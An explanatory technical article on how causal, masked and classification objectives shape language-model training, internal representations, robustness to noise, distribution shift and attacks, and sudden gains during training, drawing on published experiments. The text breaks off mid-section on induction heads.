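# Causal, masked and classification objectives for language models: how training differs and what it means for robustness

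## The three training objectives and the kinds of robustness

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers can train it to predict each word from the words before it (the causal objective), to fill in hidden words (the masked objective), or to label a whole text (the classification objective), such as marking a restaurant review "positive" or "negative". The GPT models and most of today's chatbots are trained with the causal objective. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, and the many text encoders that followed it are trained with the masked objective. Sentiment and spam classifiers use the classification objective, often as a last step on a model already trained with one of the other two.

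The choice of training objective may affect robustness, which is how well a model's performance holds up despite changes that should not matter, such as a typo, a reworded question, a new source of texts or another random seed in training. Claims that one objective gives more robust models than another are hard to assess because the models compared usually differ in more than their objective, and "robust" covers several different measurements.

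A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which are networks that turn each token into a vector of numbers and update that vector layer by layer. The updates rely on attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, and the right answers come from the text itself. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a smaller dataset for one task, usually with labels written by people.

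### Three losses on one sentence

The example in this section is the sentence "The soup was not good", with each word counted as one token, $x_1$ to $x_5$. Each objective defines a loss, a number that training reduces. All three losses consist of cross-entropy terms. Each term is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

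For a text of $T$ tokens the causal loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}(x) = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The soup sentence gives four terms: "soup" from "The", "was" from "The soup", "not" from "The soup was", and "good" from "The soup was not". (Many implementations add a start symbol, so the model predicts the first word too.) When the model predicts "not", it has no access to "good".

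For the masked loss, the training program picks a random set of positions $M$ and replaces the tokens there with a placeholder, which gives a damaged text $\tilde{x}$. The model then has to recover what was there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}(x) = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

With $M = \{2, 4\}$, the model receives "The □ was □ good", and the loss has two terms, one for "soup" and one for "not". The word "good" is now available as a clue to the fourth word, but it is not decisive, since "very" would also fit. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) points out that the model predicts the two missing words independently, so it has to predict "not" without access to "soup". The textbook also treats the causal objective as a special case of the masked one, in which everything to the right of the current position is hidden.

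Hiding two words out of five is a masking rate of 40%. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used 15%, which became a convention. Recent work often uses higher rates, such as the 20% to 50% in the experiments in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025).

The classification loss has a single term per text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x), \qquad p(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh).$$

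Here $h$ is one vector that stands for the whole text, $W$ is a matrix with one row per label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard set-up for its encoder classifier. For the soup review the loss is $-\log p(\text{negative} \mid \text{The soup was not good})$. This loss does not depend on whether the model could have predicted any of the words. Any feature of the text that helps the model predict the correct label will lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

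### How many predictions a text yields

The three objectives provide very different amounts of training signal from the same text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For a text of that length, the causal objective provides 2,047 predictions, the masked objective provides about 307 at a masking rate of 15% and about 819 at 40%, and classification provides one label.

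The gap is even wider in terms of information. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, while one token from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 could carry almost 15 bits. A label also contributes less as training goes on, because the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) shrinks as the classifier assigns more probability to the right answer.

The causal objective makes nearly seven times as many predictions per text as BERT's masked objective, but a model doesn't necessarily learn nearly seven times as much from it, because some predictions are more useful than others. Some are very easy. For example, a model needs no other context to fill the gap in "□ Kong" with "Hong". This example comes from *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which studies what the number of predictions leaves out.

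Their starting point was that a masking rate controls two quantities at once. It sets the share of tokens on which the model makes a prediction, and it sets the share of the context that is missing when it does so. To pull these apart, they pretrained BERT-large models in which the two shares differed. Predicting on fewer tokens than are hidden is simple: leave some of the hidden ones out of the loss. For the opposite case they ran each text several times with different tokens hidden, so that two passes at 20% hidden gave predictions on 40%. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the results were:

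| Tokens hidden | Tokens predicted | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 |

Making more predictions improves results, while hiding more of the context worsens them. The improvement in the last row requires eight passes over every text. The group had the resources for only one pretraining run per setting, but the effects went in the same direction on most of the five tasks they tried.

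In ordinary masked training the two shares move together, so raising the rate helps only while the extra predictions outweigh the lost context. Wettig and colleagues found the best rate to be 40% for a model of 354 million parameters, 20% for one of 124 million and 15% for one of 51 million. At 80% the large model makes more than five times as many predictions per text as at 15%, and it does worse: 80.8 on MNLI against 84.2. (It is surprising that it does so well. A model with no pretraining at all scored 61.5.)

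The count also covers only one pass over the data. In a second pass under the causal objective, the model makes the same 2,047 predictions again. Under the masked objective, a new random mask gives it new predictions to make. There are about $10^{92}$ ways to hide 15% of a 512-token text, according to *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023). This difference matters more when text is scarce than when a developer has more text than computing time.

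The remaining difference is the context used for each prediction. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) isolates this difference in an idealised setting, where a model predicts the answer to one example from other examples in its prompt. When the form of the predictor is held fixed, the objectives differ only in that the masked one conditions on all the other examples and the causal one on just the earlier ones. A causal model therefore makes many predictions, often from little context, while a masked model makes fewer, using context from both sides. Experiments are needed to show which of these teaches a model more, and they have to control for something that the loss formulas leave out.

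### Objective, attention pattern and readout

The attention pattern determines which positions in the input can draw on which others. Under causal attention, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, while under bidirectional attention it can use the whole input. For the five words of "The soup was not good", causal attention allows 15 of the 25 possible links and bidirectional attention allows all 25. With causal attention, the vector at "soup" is exactly the same in "The soup was not good" and "The soup was excellent", because later words cannot affect it.

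People tend to treat the attention pattern as part of the objective because next-token prediction doesn't work with bidirectional attention. Devlin and colleagues explain that each word could then indirectly "see itself", so the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it. The masked objective takes the answer out of the input, which makes bidirectional attention possible but not necessary.

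Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, showed how to combine the masked objective with causal attention. They moved the hidden tokens to the end of the text, each with a tag for its original position. The soup sentence becomes "The was good □₂ □₄". All the visible words now come before the gaps, so the model can predict each hidden token from words on both sides of its original position, even though it attends only to the left. Other methods have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) describes training a causal model on a masked copy of a passage followed by the intact passage, with the ordinary next-token loss on the intact part. *BidirLM* (2026), a paper on turning causal models into encoders, includes a variant of the masked loss in which the model predicts a hidden token from the position just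 before it, as a next-token model would.

Artetxe and colleagues could therefore change the objective and the attention pattern one at a time. They trained 24 models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Then they fine-tuned every model twice on six language-understanding tasks, once with causal and once with bidirectional attention, and kept the best accuracy from a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. At 355 million parameters the averages were:

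| Pretraining objective | Pretraining attention | Predictions from $n$ tokens | Fine-tuned with causal attention | Fine-tuned with bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal | causal | $n$ | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| masked | causal | about $0.15n$ | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| masked | bidirectional | about $0.15n$ | 81.0 | 88.0 |

With causal attention, switching from the causal to the masked objective lowers the score by 0.6 points, although it removes 85% of the predictions. Keeping the masked objective and switching from causal to bidirectional attention raises the score by 2.8 points. Most of the apparent advantage of masked language modelling therefore seems to come from the attention pattern, at least at this size and on these tasks. The group trained the model with causal attention and the masked objective only at 125 and 355 million parameters, so the two effects can't be cleanly separated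 at larger sizes. At 6.7 billion parameters, the only available comparison changes both the objective and the attention pattern, with the causal model scoring 88.6 and the masked bidirectional model 91.0.

The table also shows that a causal model loses almost nine points when it is fine-tuned with bidirectional attention, and a masked bidirectional model loses seven when it is fine-tuned with causal attention. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that such switches work poorly, though the score of the model in the middle row barely changes. An experiment that fine-tunes all its models with the same attention pattern is therefore not necessarily a fair comparison, because only some of them may have been pretrained with that pattern.

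The readout, meaning how the network produces a label, is another separate choice. A common method is pooling, which averages the vectors at all positions and feeds the average to a classifier layer. Another is to use the vector at a single position. Devlin and colleagues put a special classification token at the front of every text and used its final vector. That works because attention in BERT is bidirectional. In a causal model, the first position can attend only to itself, so the readout has to use the last token instead. Pooling works with either attention pattern, but in a causal model the average includes the vectors of early words, which contain no information about the words after them.

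A model can also classify text without a classifier layer by producing the label as a word. Kasa and colleagues gave a masked model the text followed by "The label is □" and compared the probabilities of the possible labels in the gap. They used a causal model in two ways. The label-last classifier reads the text and predicts the label as the final token, in one pass. The class-conditional classifier puts the label first, computes $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the whole text given each label, and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. This takes one pass per label. Their other two classifiers were an encoder with a classifier layer and a masked diffusion model, which learns to recover text with anywhere from almost none to all of it hidden. The five classifiers differ in objective, attention and readout, so a difference in their scores need not come from the objective.

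The same caution applies to any comparison of "encoders" with "decoders". In current usage, an encoder is a Transformer with bidirectional attention and a decoder is one with causal attention. In practice, the two also differ in training objective and often in readout. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT model the same size as OpenAI's first GPT and described the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. BERT averaged 79.6 on the GLUE collection of language tasks and GPT averaged 75.1, but BERT also had a different objective, more training data and an additional task of judging whether two sentences belong together. The group then ran a fairer test, with the same data and without the additional task. The masked model still scored higher than the causal one, by 83.9 to 82.1 on MNLI and by 86.5 to 77.5 on a paraphrase task, but the two models still differed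 in both objective and attention pattern.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues control more variables. Their models share architecture, size and training data, and all use bidirectional attention in fine-tuning, with mean pooling wherever the task needs one vector for a whole text. In pretraining, however, the causal objective is paired with causal attention and the masked objective with bidirectional attention, so the comparison measures the combined effect of objective and attention pattern. Also, only the causal models have to change their attention pattern between pretraining and fine-tuning.

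### Five kinds of robustness

Input noise is random damage to a text, such as dropped, replaced or misspelt words. Kasa and colleagues simulate scanning errors and truncated reviews by removing a given percentage of tokens at random or replacing them with random tokens from the vocabulary. Robustness to noise is measured by comparing scores on clean and damaged texts at several levels of damage. No model can maintain its score indefinitely as the damage increases, because noise sometimes destroys the information needed to answer. If "The soup was not good" loses the word "not", for example, "positive" becomes a reasonable answer. BERT's pretraining already included a little of this noise. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of tokens for prediction and replaced a tenth of those, or 1.5% of all tokens, with random ones.

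Deliberately chosen edits are a harder test than random ones because an attacker searches for the most harmful change. The attacker might replace "soup" with "broth", then "good" with "great", and keep substituting words that preserve the meaning for a human reader until the model's answer changes. Researchers report the model's accuracy under attack, or the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the attacker causes the model to misclassify. Both figures depend on how many words the attacker may change and how many attempts are allowed. A model can have a high average score over random edits even when nearly every text has an edit that would make it fail, so accuracy on random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

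With distribution shift the individual texts are undamaged, but the test data differ as a whole from the training data. The danger is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 training reviews the negative ones mention soup and the positive ones do not. A classifier that looks only for the word "soup" is right 95% of the time. To expose it, researchers divide the test set into groups by label and feature, here negative with soup, negative without, positive with and positive without. They compute the accuracy in each group and report the lowest:

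$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\, \text{accuracy}(g).$$

A model can do well on one kind of robustness and fail on another. The soup classifier scores zero, but it would do fairly well on a noise test. If a tenth of all words were dropped at random, its cue word would remain in about nine of ten reviews where it occurs once.

The form or direction of a question matters when a model has to recall facts. Its effect is measured as the difference in accuracy between a familiar way of asking and an unfamiliar one with the same content. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* tests a simple case, where a model learns statements of the form "A > B" and then has to complete "B <". Ordinary next-token training leaves a gap in accuracy between the two directions, and masked training closes it.

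Robustness to training settings matters more to developers than to users. Fine-tuning, or further training, is stable when its result depends little on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and on the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and the starting values of any new layer. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger BERT model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted fine-tuning several times and kept the model that did best on held-out data. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the published score leaves out the failed runs, and measuring stability requires reporting how much scores vary across runs. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned each model at six learning rates with five seeds each. Over the rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, scores varied less after causal pretraining than after masked pretraining. The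 causal objective was therefore more robust on this test but less robust on reversed questions, although the two findings come from different models.

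## What each layer keeps when the same Transformer is trained on different tasks

In a Transformer, the vector at each position starts out representing one token and its place in the text. By the top layer, it has to support the prediction the objective requires. In "The soup was not good", the top vector at "was" is used to predict "not" under the causal objective and "was" itself under the masked objective. The layers in between therefore have to transform the vector differently, and a damaged word may disturb them differently.

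Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained one architecture on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation. The network was tiny by current standards, with six layers, 512-number vectors and eight attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel) per layer. The three tasks shared training data and starting weights. The main dataset held 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs from the WMT 2017 translation competition, and the two language models used only the English side. The researchers found the same patterns with other starting weights, less data and 38 million English–French pairs.

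The causal model had causal attention, while the masked model and the translation encoder had bidirectional attention. Differences between the masked model and the translation encoder therefore come from the task, but differences between the causal and masked models could come from either the objective or the attention pattern.

### Two measures of what a vector contains

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an input token $X$ and the vector $Z$ at its position,

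$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the token beforehand and $H(X \mid Z)$ is what remains once the vector is known. The result is zero if the vector gives no clue to the token, and $H(X)$ if it settles the matter.

Vectors are continuous, so Voita and colleagues converted them into categories. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster number as $Z$. A cluster's number identifies the token if the cluster contains only occurrences of "soup", but not if it mixes "soup", "stew" and "salad". With 1,000 tokens, $Z$ can carry at most about 10 bits of information about the token's identity.

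Such estimates are rough, so the group also used a similarity score called projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis. It takes two sets of vectors for the same tokens, for instance from two layers, and finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate best. The score runs from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (each set is a linear transformation of the other). It can compare separately trained networks even though their individual dimensions don't correspond.

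By this score, changing the task changed the vectors far more than changing the starting weights did. The masked model and the translation encoder resembled each other more than either resembled the causal model. This could be because they share an attention pattern, or because both tasks concern the current token rather than the next one.

### Layer by layer

In the causal model, information about the current token falls steadily from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token builds up. A separate test examined which vectors lie closest together and found that, in higher layers, these neighbors shared the previous word less often and the following word more often. The model also first accumulated information about how a word connects grammatically to the words on its left, then lost it as the prediction formed.

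When the masked model is given intact text, information about the current token falls at first and then recovers in the top two layers. The identity of the neighbouring words matters most at the second layer and less after that. Voita and colleagues describe this as two stages, encoding context and then reconstructing the token. A single position can regain lost information because attention brings it in from other positions, even though a whole layer can't contain more about the input than the layer below it.

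| Model | Attention | Current token's identity | Other changes towards the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | causal | falls steadily | the next token becomes easier to identify |
| Masked | bidirectional | falls, then recovers in the top two layers | neighbouring words matter less after layer 2 |
| Translation encoder | bidirectional | falls only slightly | each layer changes the vectors less than the one before |

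The translation encoder also has bidirectional attention, but it does not go through the fall and recovery. The two stages therefore seem to come from the masked objective rather than the attention pattern.

Voita and colleagues suggested two reasons why masked pretraining might have given better results than causal pretraining at the time. The top of a causal model has discarded much of the information about the current token and its past, and its attention cannot reach future tokens. Later experiments by Artetxe and colleagues point mainly to this difference in attention.

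Information described as "discarded" may still be present. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that causal models map different inputs to different vectors, so the input remains recoverable in principle. In its measurements on 100 prompts, the margin between different inputs grew with depth. A fall in mutual information means that tokens no longer cluster neatly by identity, but a fine trace of that identity can remain.

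### Which layers a damaged word should disturb

In a 2019 study, Voita and colleagues gave the masked model damaged sentences, with random words in place of some of the originals. At those positions, information about the random word decreased from layer to layer, while information about the original word increased.

They also measured each token's influence by blocking attention to it at one layer and recording how far the vectors at other positions moved. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in every layer of the causal model, but they were not the most influential in the lower layers of the masked model. They suspected that masked training, which hides some words and swaps others, discourages the model from relying on a single word before its context is clear. To check, they retrained the causal and translation models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence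 of rare tokens disappeared.

The experiments did not measure how damaged input changes a model's final answers, so the implications for robustness are inferred. In a masked model, a wrong word should disturb the lowest layers at its own position most, and the disturbance should shrink towards the top wherever the context is enough to identify the original. Where the context is not enough, as with the replaced "not" in the soup review, the top layers may reconstruct the wrong word. In a causal model, later positions can draw on the damaged token at every layer, and nothing to its right can help correct it. A typo often splits a word into rare pieces, so the effect could be large at all depths.

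The retraining experiment suggests that part of this contrast comes from noise in the training input rather than from what the model predicts. An encoder pretrained with mask symbols but without random replacements has had less training in predicting a word different from the one in its input. Fine-tuning can also change what the layers keep.

### The space taken up by the mask symbol

Voita and colleagues plotted the vectors of "is", "are", "was" and "were", with 15% of the tokens masked. In the first layer, the masked positions formed a separate cluster, and they merged with the words they stood for only in higher layers. The mask token, shown as □ in the soup example, fills a large share of positions in pretraining but never appears in ordinary text. *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) examines what the model loses as a result.

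They took RoBERTa-base, a widely used successor to BERT with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and ran about 5 million tokens through it twice, once with 15% of them masked and once intact. At each layer they computed the effective rank, meaning the smallest number of directions that accounts for 90% of the variation among the vectors:

$$\mathrm{rank}_{0.9}(H) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2} \ge 0.9\Big\}.$$

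Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of the matrix of vectors $H$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. In almost every layer, the effective rank was lower for intact text than for masked text, and the difference grew with depth. The model used some directions only to represent mask symbols, which intact text does not contain. BERT's practice of leaving a tenth of the selected tokens unchanged and replacing another tenth with random ones did not eliminate the difference.

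Meng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. All mask symbols enter the network with the same vector plus a position signal, so at first they vary in few directions. At the top they have to encode predictions over a whole vocabulary, which takes many. Suppose every direction they used also belonged to the space of real tokens. Let $R^l$ be the difference between the real-token vectors at layer $l$ and the nearest matrix whose rows are all identical. For self-attention the authors derive

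$$\lVert R^{l}\rVert \le 4\epsilon\,\lVert R^{l-1}\rVert^{3},$$

with $\epsilon$ depending on the attention weights and on how the mask vectors combine the real ones. Once the difference is small enough, repeated cubing drives it to zero. The real-token vectors would become identical, and so would the mask vectors built from them, which contradicts the many directions needed at the top. The proof leaves out the feed-forward parts of each layer and the residual connections that carry a layer's input past it, and the bound only forces a collapse if the difference is small to begin with. The measurement on RoBERTa is better evidence than the theorem.

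The proposed fix, MAE-LM, keeps mask symbols out of the encoder, which processes only the visible tokens, with their original positions. A four-layer auxiliary network then takes the encoder's output and the mask symbols and predicts the missing words. Developers discard this network after pretraining. Pretraining takes about the same amount of compute, because the encoder has 15% fewer tokens to process.

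The group pretrained MAE-LM and their own RoBERTa on the same 16 GB of text and took the median of five fine-tuning seeds. The GLUE average rose from 85.2 to 86.1. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 78.3% to 81.1%. The GLUE gain is uneven. About half of it comes from RTE, a task with only 2,500 training examples, and the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell by 1.2 points. Variants of the method help to locate the cause:

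| Pretraining set-up | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Mask symbols in the encoder (standard) | 85.2 |
| The same, plus the auxiliary network | 85.1 |
| Random words instead of mask symbols | 85.1 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, but reset before the auxiliary network | 85.9 |
| No mask symbols in the encoder (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |

The auxiliary network brings no benefit by itself. Using random words avoids the idle directions but spoils the context for the other predictions, so there is no net gain. MAE-LM also closed the rank gap and kept a higher effective rank than RoBERTa after fine-tuning on MNLI. All the scores are for clean text, so it is still unknown whether the recovered directions make a model more tolerant of noise.

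Causal models have no mask symbol, but Meng and colleagues point out that a token common in pretraining but absent later could take up space in the same way. They did not test this.

The mask symbol matters more directly in masked diffusion models, because they generate text by filling in masks. *Elastic-dLLM* (2026) shows that the vectors of mask symbols and finished tokens form two separate clusters. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 worked examples, 10 of them relevant, asked for a one-token answer and added extra mask symbols after the answer slot. The accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch by masked diffusion, fell steadily as the number of masks grew. Dream, which started from the weights of the causal model Qwen2.5, lost 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. The researchers removed much of the effect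 by fine-tuning with a loss that penalises predictions for varying with the number of masks.

### Geometry in newer models

Recent work focuses more on how the vectors are spread out than on what they encode. Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to point in a few shared directions rather than spread evenly. Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024), as reviewed in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), found that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of causal models and varies less across layers in encoders. *Layer by Layer* (2025) likewise reports that vectors in the middle layers of causal Transformers are compressed, but often work better for other tasks than those from the final layer.

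The most useful layer also depends on the readout. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on every layer of 25 models. The median position of the best layer was 73% of the way up in encoders and 54% in decoders, but the study tested decoders only on multiple-choice questions. Across all models, the best layer was in the first third in 61% of cases with mean pooling, and in the last third in 67% of cases with a classification token. The study compares existing models and treats the training objective as a description of each group, not as a cause.

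*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream by how much each layer changes the direction of its input. LLaDA's first 13 layers changed it very little, with cosine similarities above 0.95, and most of the change came near the top. Qwen2.5 had no comparable stretch of layers. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on grade-school mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5 kept 42% with four skipped. Tolerating skipped layers does not necessarily mean that a model will tolerate damaged text.

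Dream closely followed Qwen2.5 despite its later diffusion training, so a model's earlier training can matter more than its latest objective. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 differ in training data and attention pattern as well as objective, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind. Goel and colleagues interpret LLaDA's early layers as more "global", meaning less dominated by the most recent tokens. But Piskorz and colleagues found that LLaDA did best when the relevant examples were right next to the masked answer, so its behaviour is less global than that interpretation suggests.

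### Predicting vectors as well as words

If masked training ties vectors closely to particular words, a different target might loosen the tie. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, added a second loss to the masked one. The encoder processes part of a text, and a predictor network has to match the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder gives for the missing stretches. This is latent prediction, an approach known from image models as a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The total loss is

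$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}},$$

where training also adjusts the weight $\lambda$. Boukhari trained this hybrid and a purely masked model for three passes over a Wikipedia corpus, then compared their sentence vectors by uniformity:

$$U = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\big].$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of two random sentences, scaled to length 1. $U$ is 0 if all sentences have the same vector, and about −4 if the vectors are spread evenly in a space of this size.

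The main reported result is a uniformity of −0.16 or lower for the hybrid, against −0.05 for the masked model. Both figures are for movie reviews with mean pooling. The hybrid reached only −0.134 on a paraphrase dataset, so the −0.16 bound does not hold everywhere, but the hybrid was more uniform than the masked model on all five datasets and with all four ways of pooling. Both models are still close to the collapsed end of the scale. If all pairs of sentences were equally far apart, −0.16 would mean a cosine similarity of 0.96 between any two of them, and −0.05 a similarity of almost 0.99. With mean pooling, the hybrid's effective rank (by a slightly different formula) was a little lower than the masked model's on every dataset, so the hybrid did not use more dimensions in general.

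Boukhari tested surface-word content by training a linear classifier to predict a sentence's most frequent token from the sentence's vector. With attention-weighted pooling, the classifier was 5.5 to 9.1 points less accurate on the hybrid's vectors. Vectors that depend less on exact words might hold up better when a word is replaced with a synonym, but Boukhari did not test this. The models performed about equally on the tasks themselves, with the hybrid scoring 67.6% and the masked model 68.7% on movie-review sentiment. Both scores are low, as expected from such a short training run with the encoder frozen.

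The masked loss is probably essential in this combination. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained a BERT-large network on 100,000 sentences with latent prediction alone, and its vectors collapsed towards one another with all five random seeds. They attribute this to the many good fillers that a gap in a text can have. "The soup was not □" could end in "good", "hot" or "ready", and a network that must output one vector under a squared-error loss does best by predicting their average, which may not correspond to any word. It can lower the loss further by making the alternatives' vectors more alike. Cross-entropy lets a model give each filler its own probability. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), which adds latent prediction to masked diffusion, also lists the word-level loss as one of its safeguards against collapse.

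## Sudden gains during training in BERT-style and GPT-style models

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly during training, but some abilities appear suddenly. In BERT-style models, attention heads that follow grammatical relations form suddenly, and grammatical ability jumps soon after. In GPT-style models, attention heads that continue repeated sequences form at the same time as the model's use of long contexts sharply improves. If a model's weaknesses depend on what it learns first, the course of training could affect its robustness.

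### Word frequency comes first

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained a BERT and a GPT-2 of nearly equal size on the same 25.6 million sentence pairs. They also trained two LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, with one using only the words to the left and the other using both sides. At about 200 points in training, they measured each model's surprisal, $-\log_2 p(w)$, for 611 words from a checklist of children's vocabulary. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance level to the lowest value the model reached.

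All four models' predictions first moved towards each word's overall frequency, regardless of context. They then moved towards bigram frequencies, which depend only on the adjacent words, and later became more nuanced. The first stage can make a prediction worse. "Lollipop" is so rare that its overall frequency gives a worse prediction than chance, but the LSTM's surprisal still shifted towards the value based on that frequency. Frequency accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned each word, compared with 1% in children.

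The models differed in one respect, the effect of word class. With word frequency controlled for, GPT-2 and the left-to-right LSTM learned nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives, while BERT and the bidirectional LSTM showed no significant effect. The models split by direction of context rather than type of network, so access to the words on the right is a likely cause.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found a more general version of this order in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. Their Transformers first learned interactions among a few tokens, and continued to learn interactions among many tokens after they had stopped improving on the simpler ones.

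### Grammar heads in masked models

In a dependency parse, every word but one attaches to a parent word. In "The soup was not good", "soup" attaches to "good" as its subject, and "not" attaches to "good" as its negation. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) use "syntactic attention structure" to mean a model's tendency to form attention heads that specialise in such relations. One head might link subjects to their predicates, and another adjectives to nouns.

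The attachment score measures the structure as the share of words whose parent is identified correctly, using the best attention head for each grammatical relation. A head's predicted parent for a given word is the word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction.

The group trained BERT-base models with three seeds and a masking rate of 15%. In every run the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score jumped at the start of the drop, and results after fine-tuning improved at the same time. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply only after that. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself", and a model gets a pair right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy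 with continuous measures, so a pass-or-fail threshold did not create them.

The order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but both could have another cause. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the structure during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, $\gamma$ adds up the largest attention weight in each direction across all heads and layers. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The averages over three seeds were:

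| Syntactic attention structure | Masked loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Masked loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

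Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had almost caught up with the standard model on GLUE, but its BLiMP score was still 13 points lower. Promoting the structure kept BLiMP scores high but gave the worst loss and the worst GLUE scores.

The suppressed model also had an earlier drop in loss, at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that relies on distant words more than on close grammatical neighbours. They suspected that the two strategies compete, so they tried suppressing the structure only briefly. A model suppressed for 3,000 steps later formed the structure faster and had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer significant at 300,000. Longer suppression weakened the later jump and eventually prevented it. Lifting the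 suppression in the middle of the alternative strategy's drop in loss produced the worst models.

This is causal evidence, though the intervention is not perfectly targeted. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed model attended less to nearby words in general, which could account for some of the damage. Comparing finished models would not have shown the effect. Across 25 BERT models that differ only in their seeds, the attachment score was unrelated to either masked loss or BLiMP accuracy, possibly because the structure only has to reach a certain level. In the promoted model, the BLiMP jump came before the attachment score had levelled off.

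### Induction heads in causal models

In-context learning here broadly means that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked it in 34 causal models through training, measuring it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

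Induction heads formed in the same window. They continue a repeated sequence, so that after "miso soup … miso" the model expects "soup". This takes two heads in different layers:

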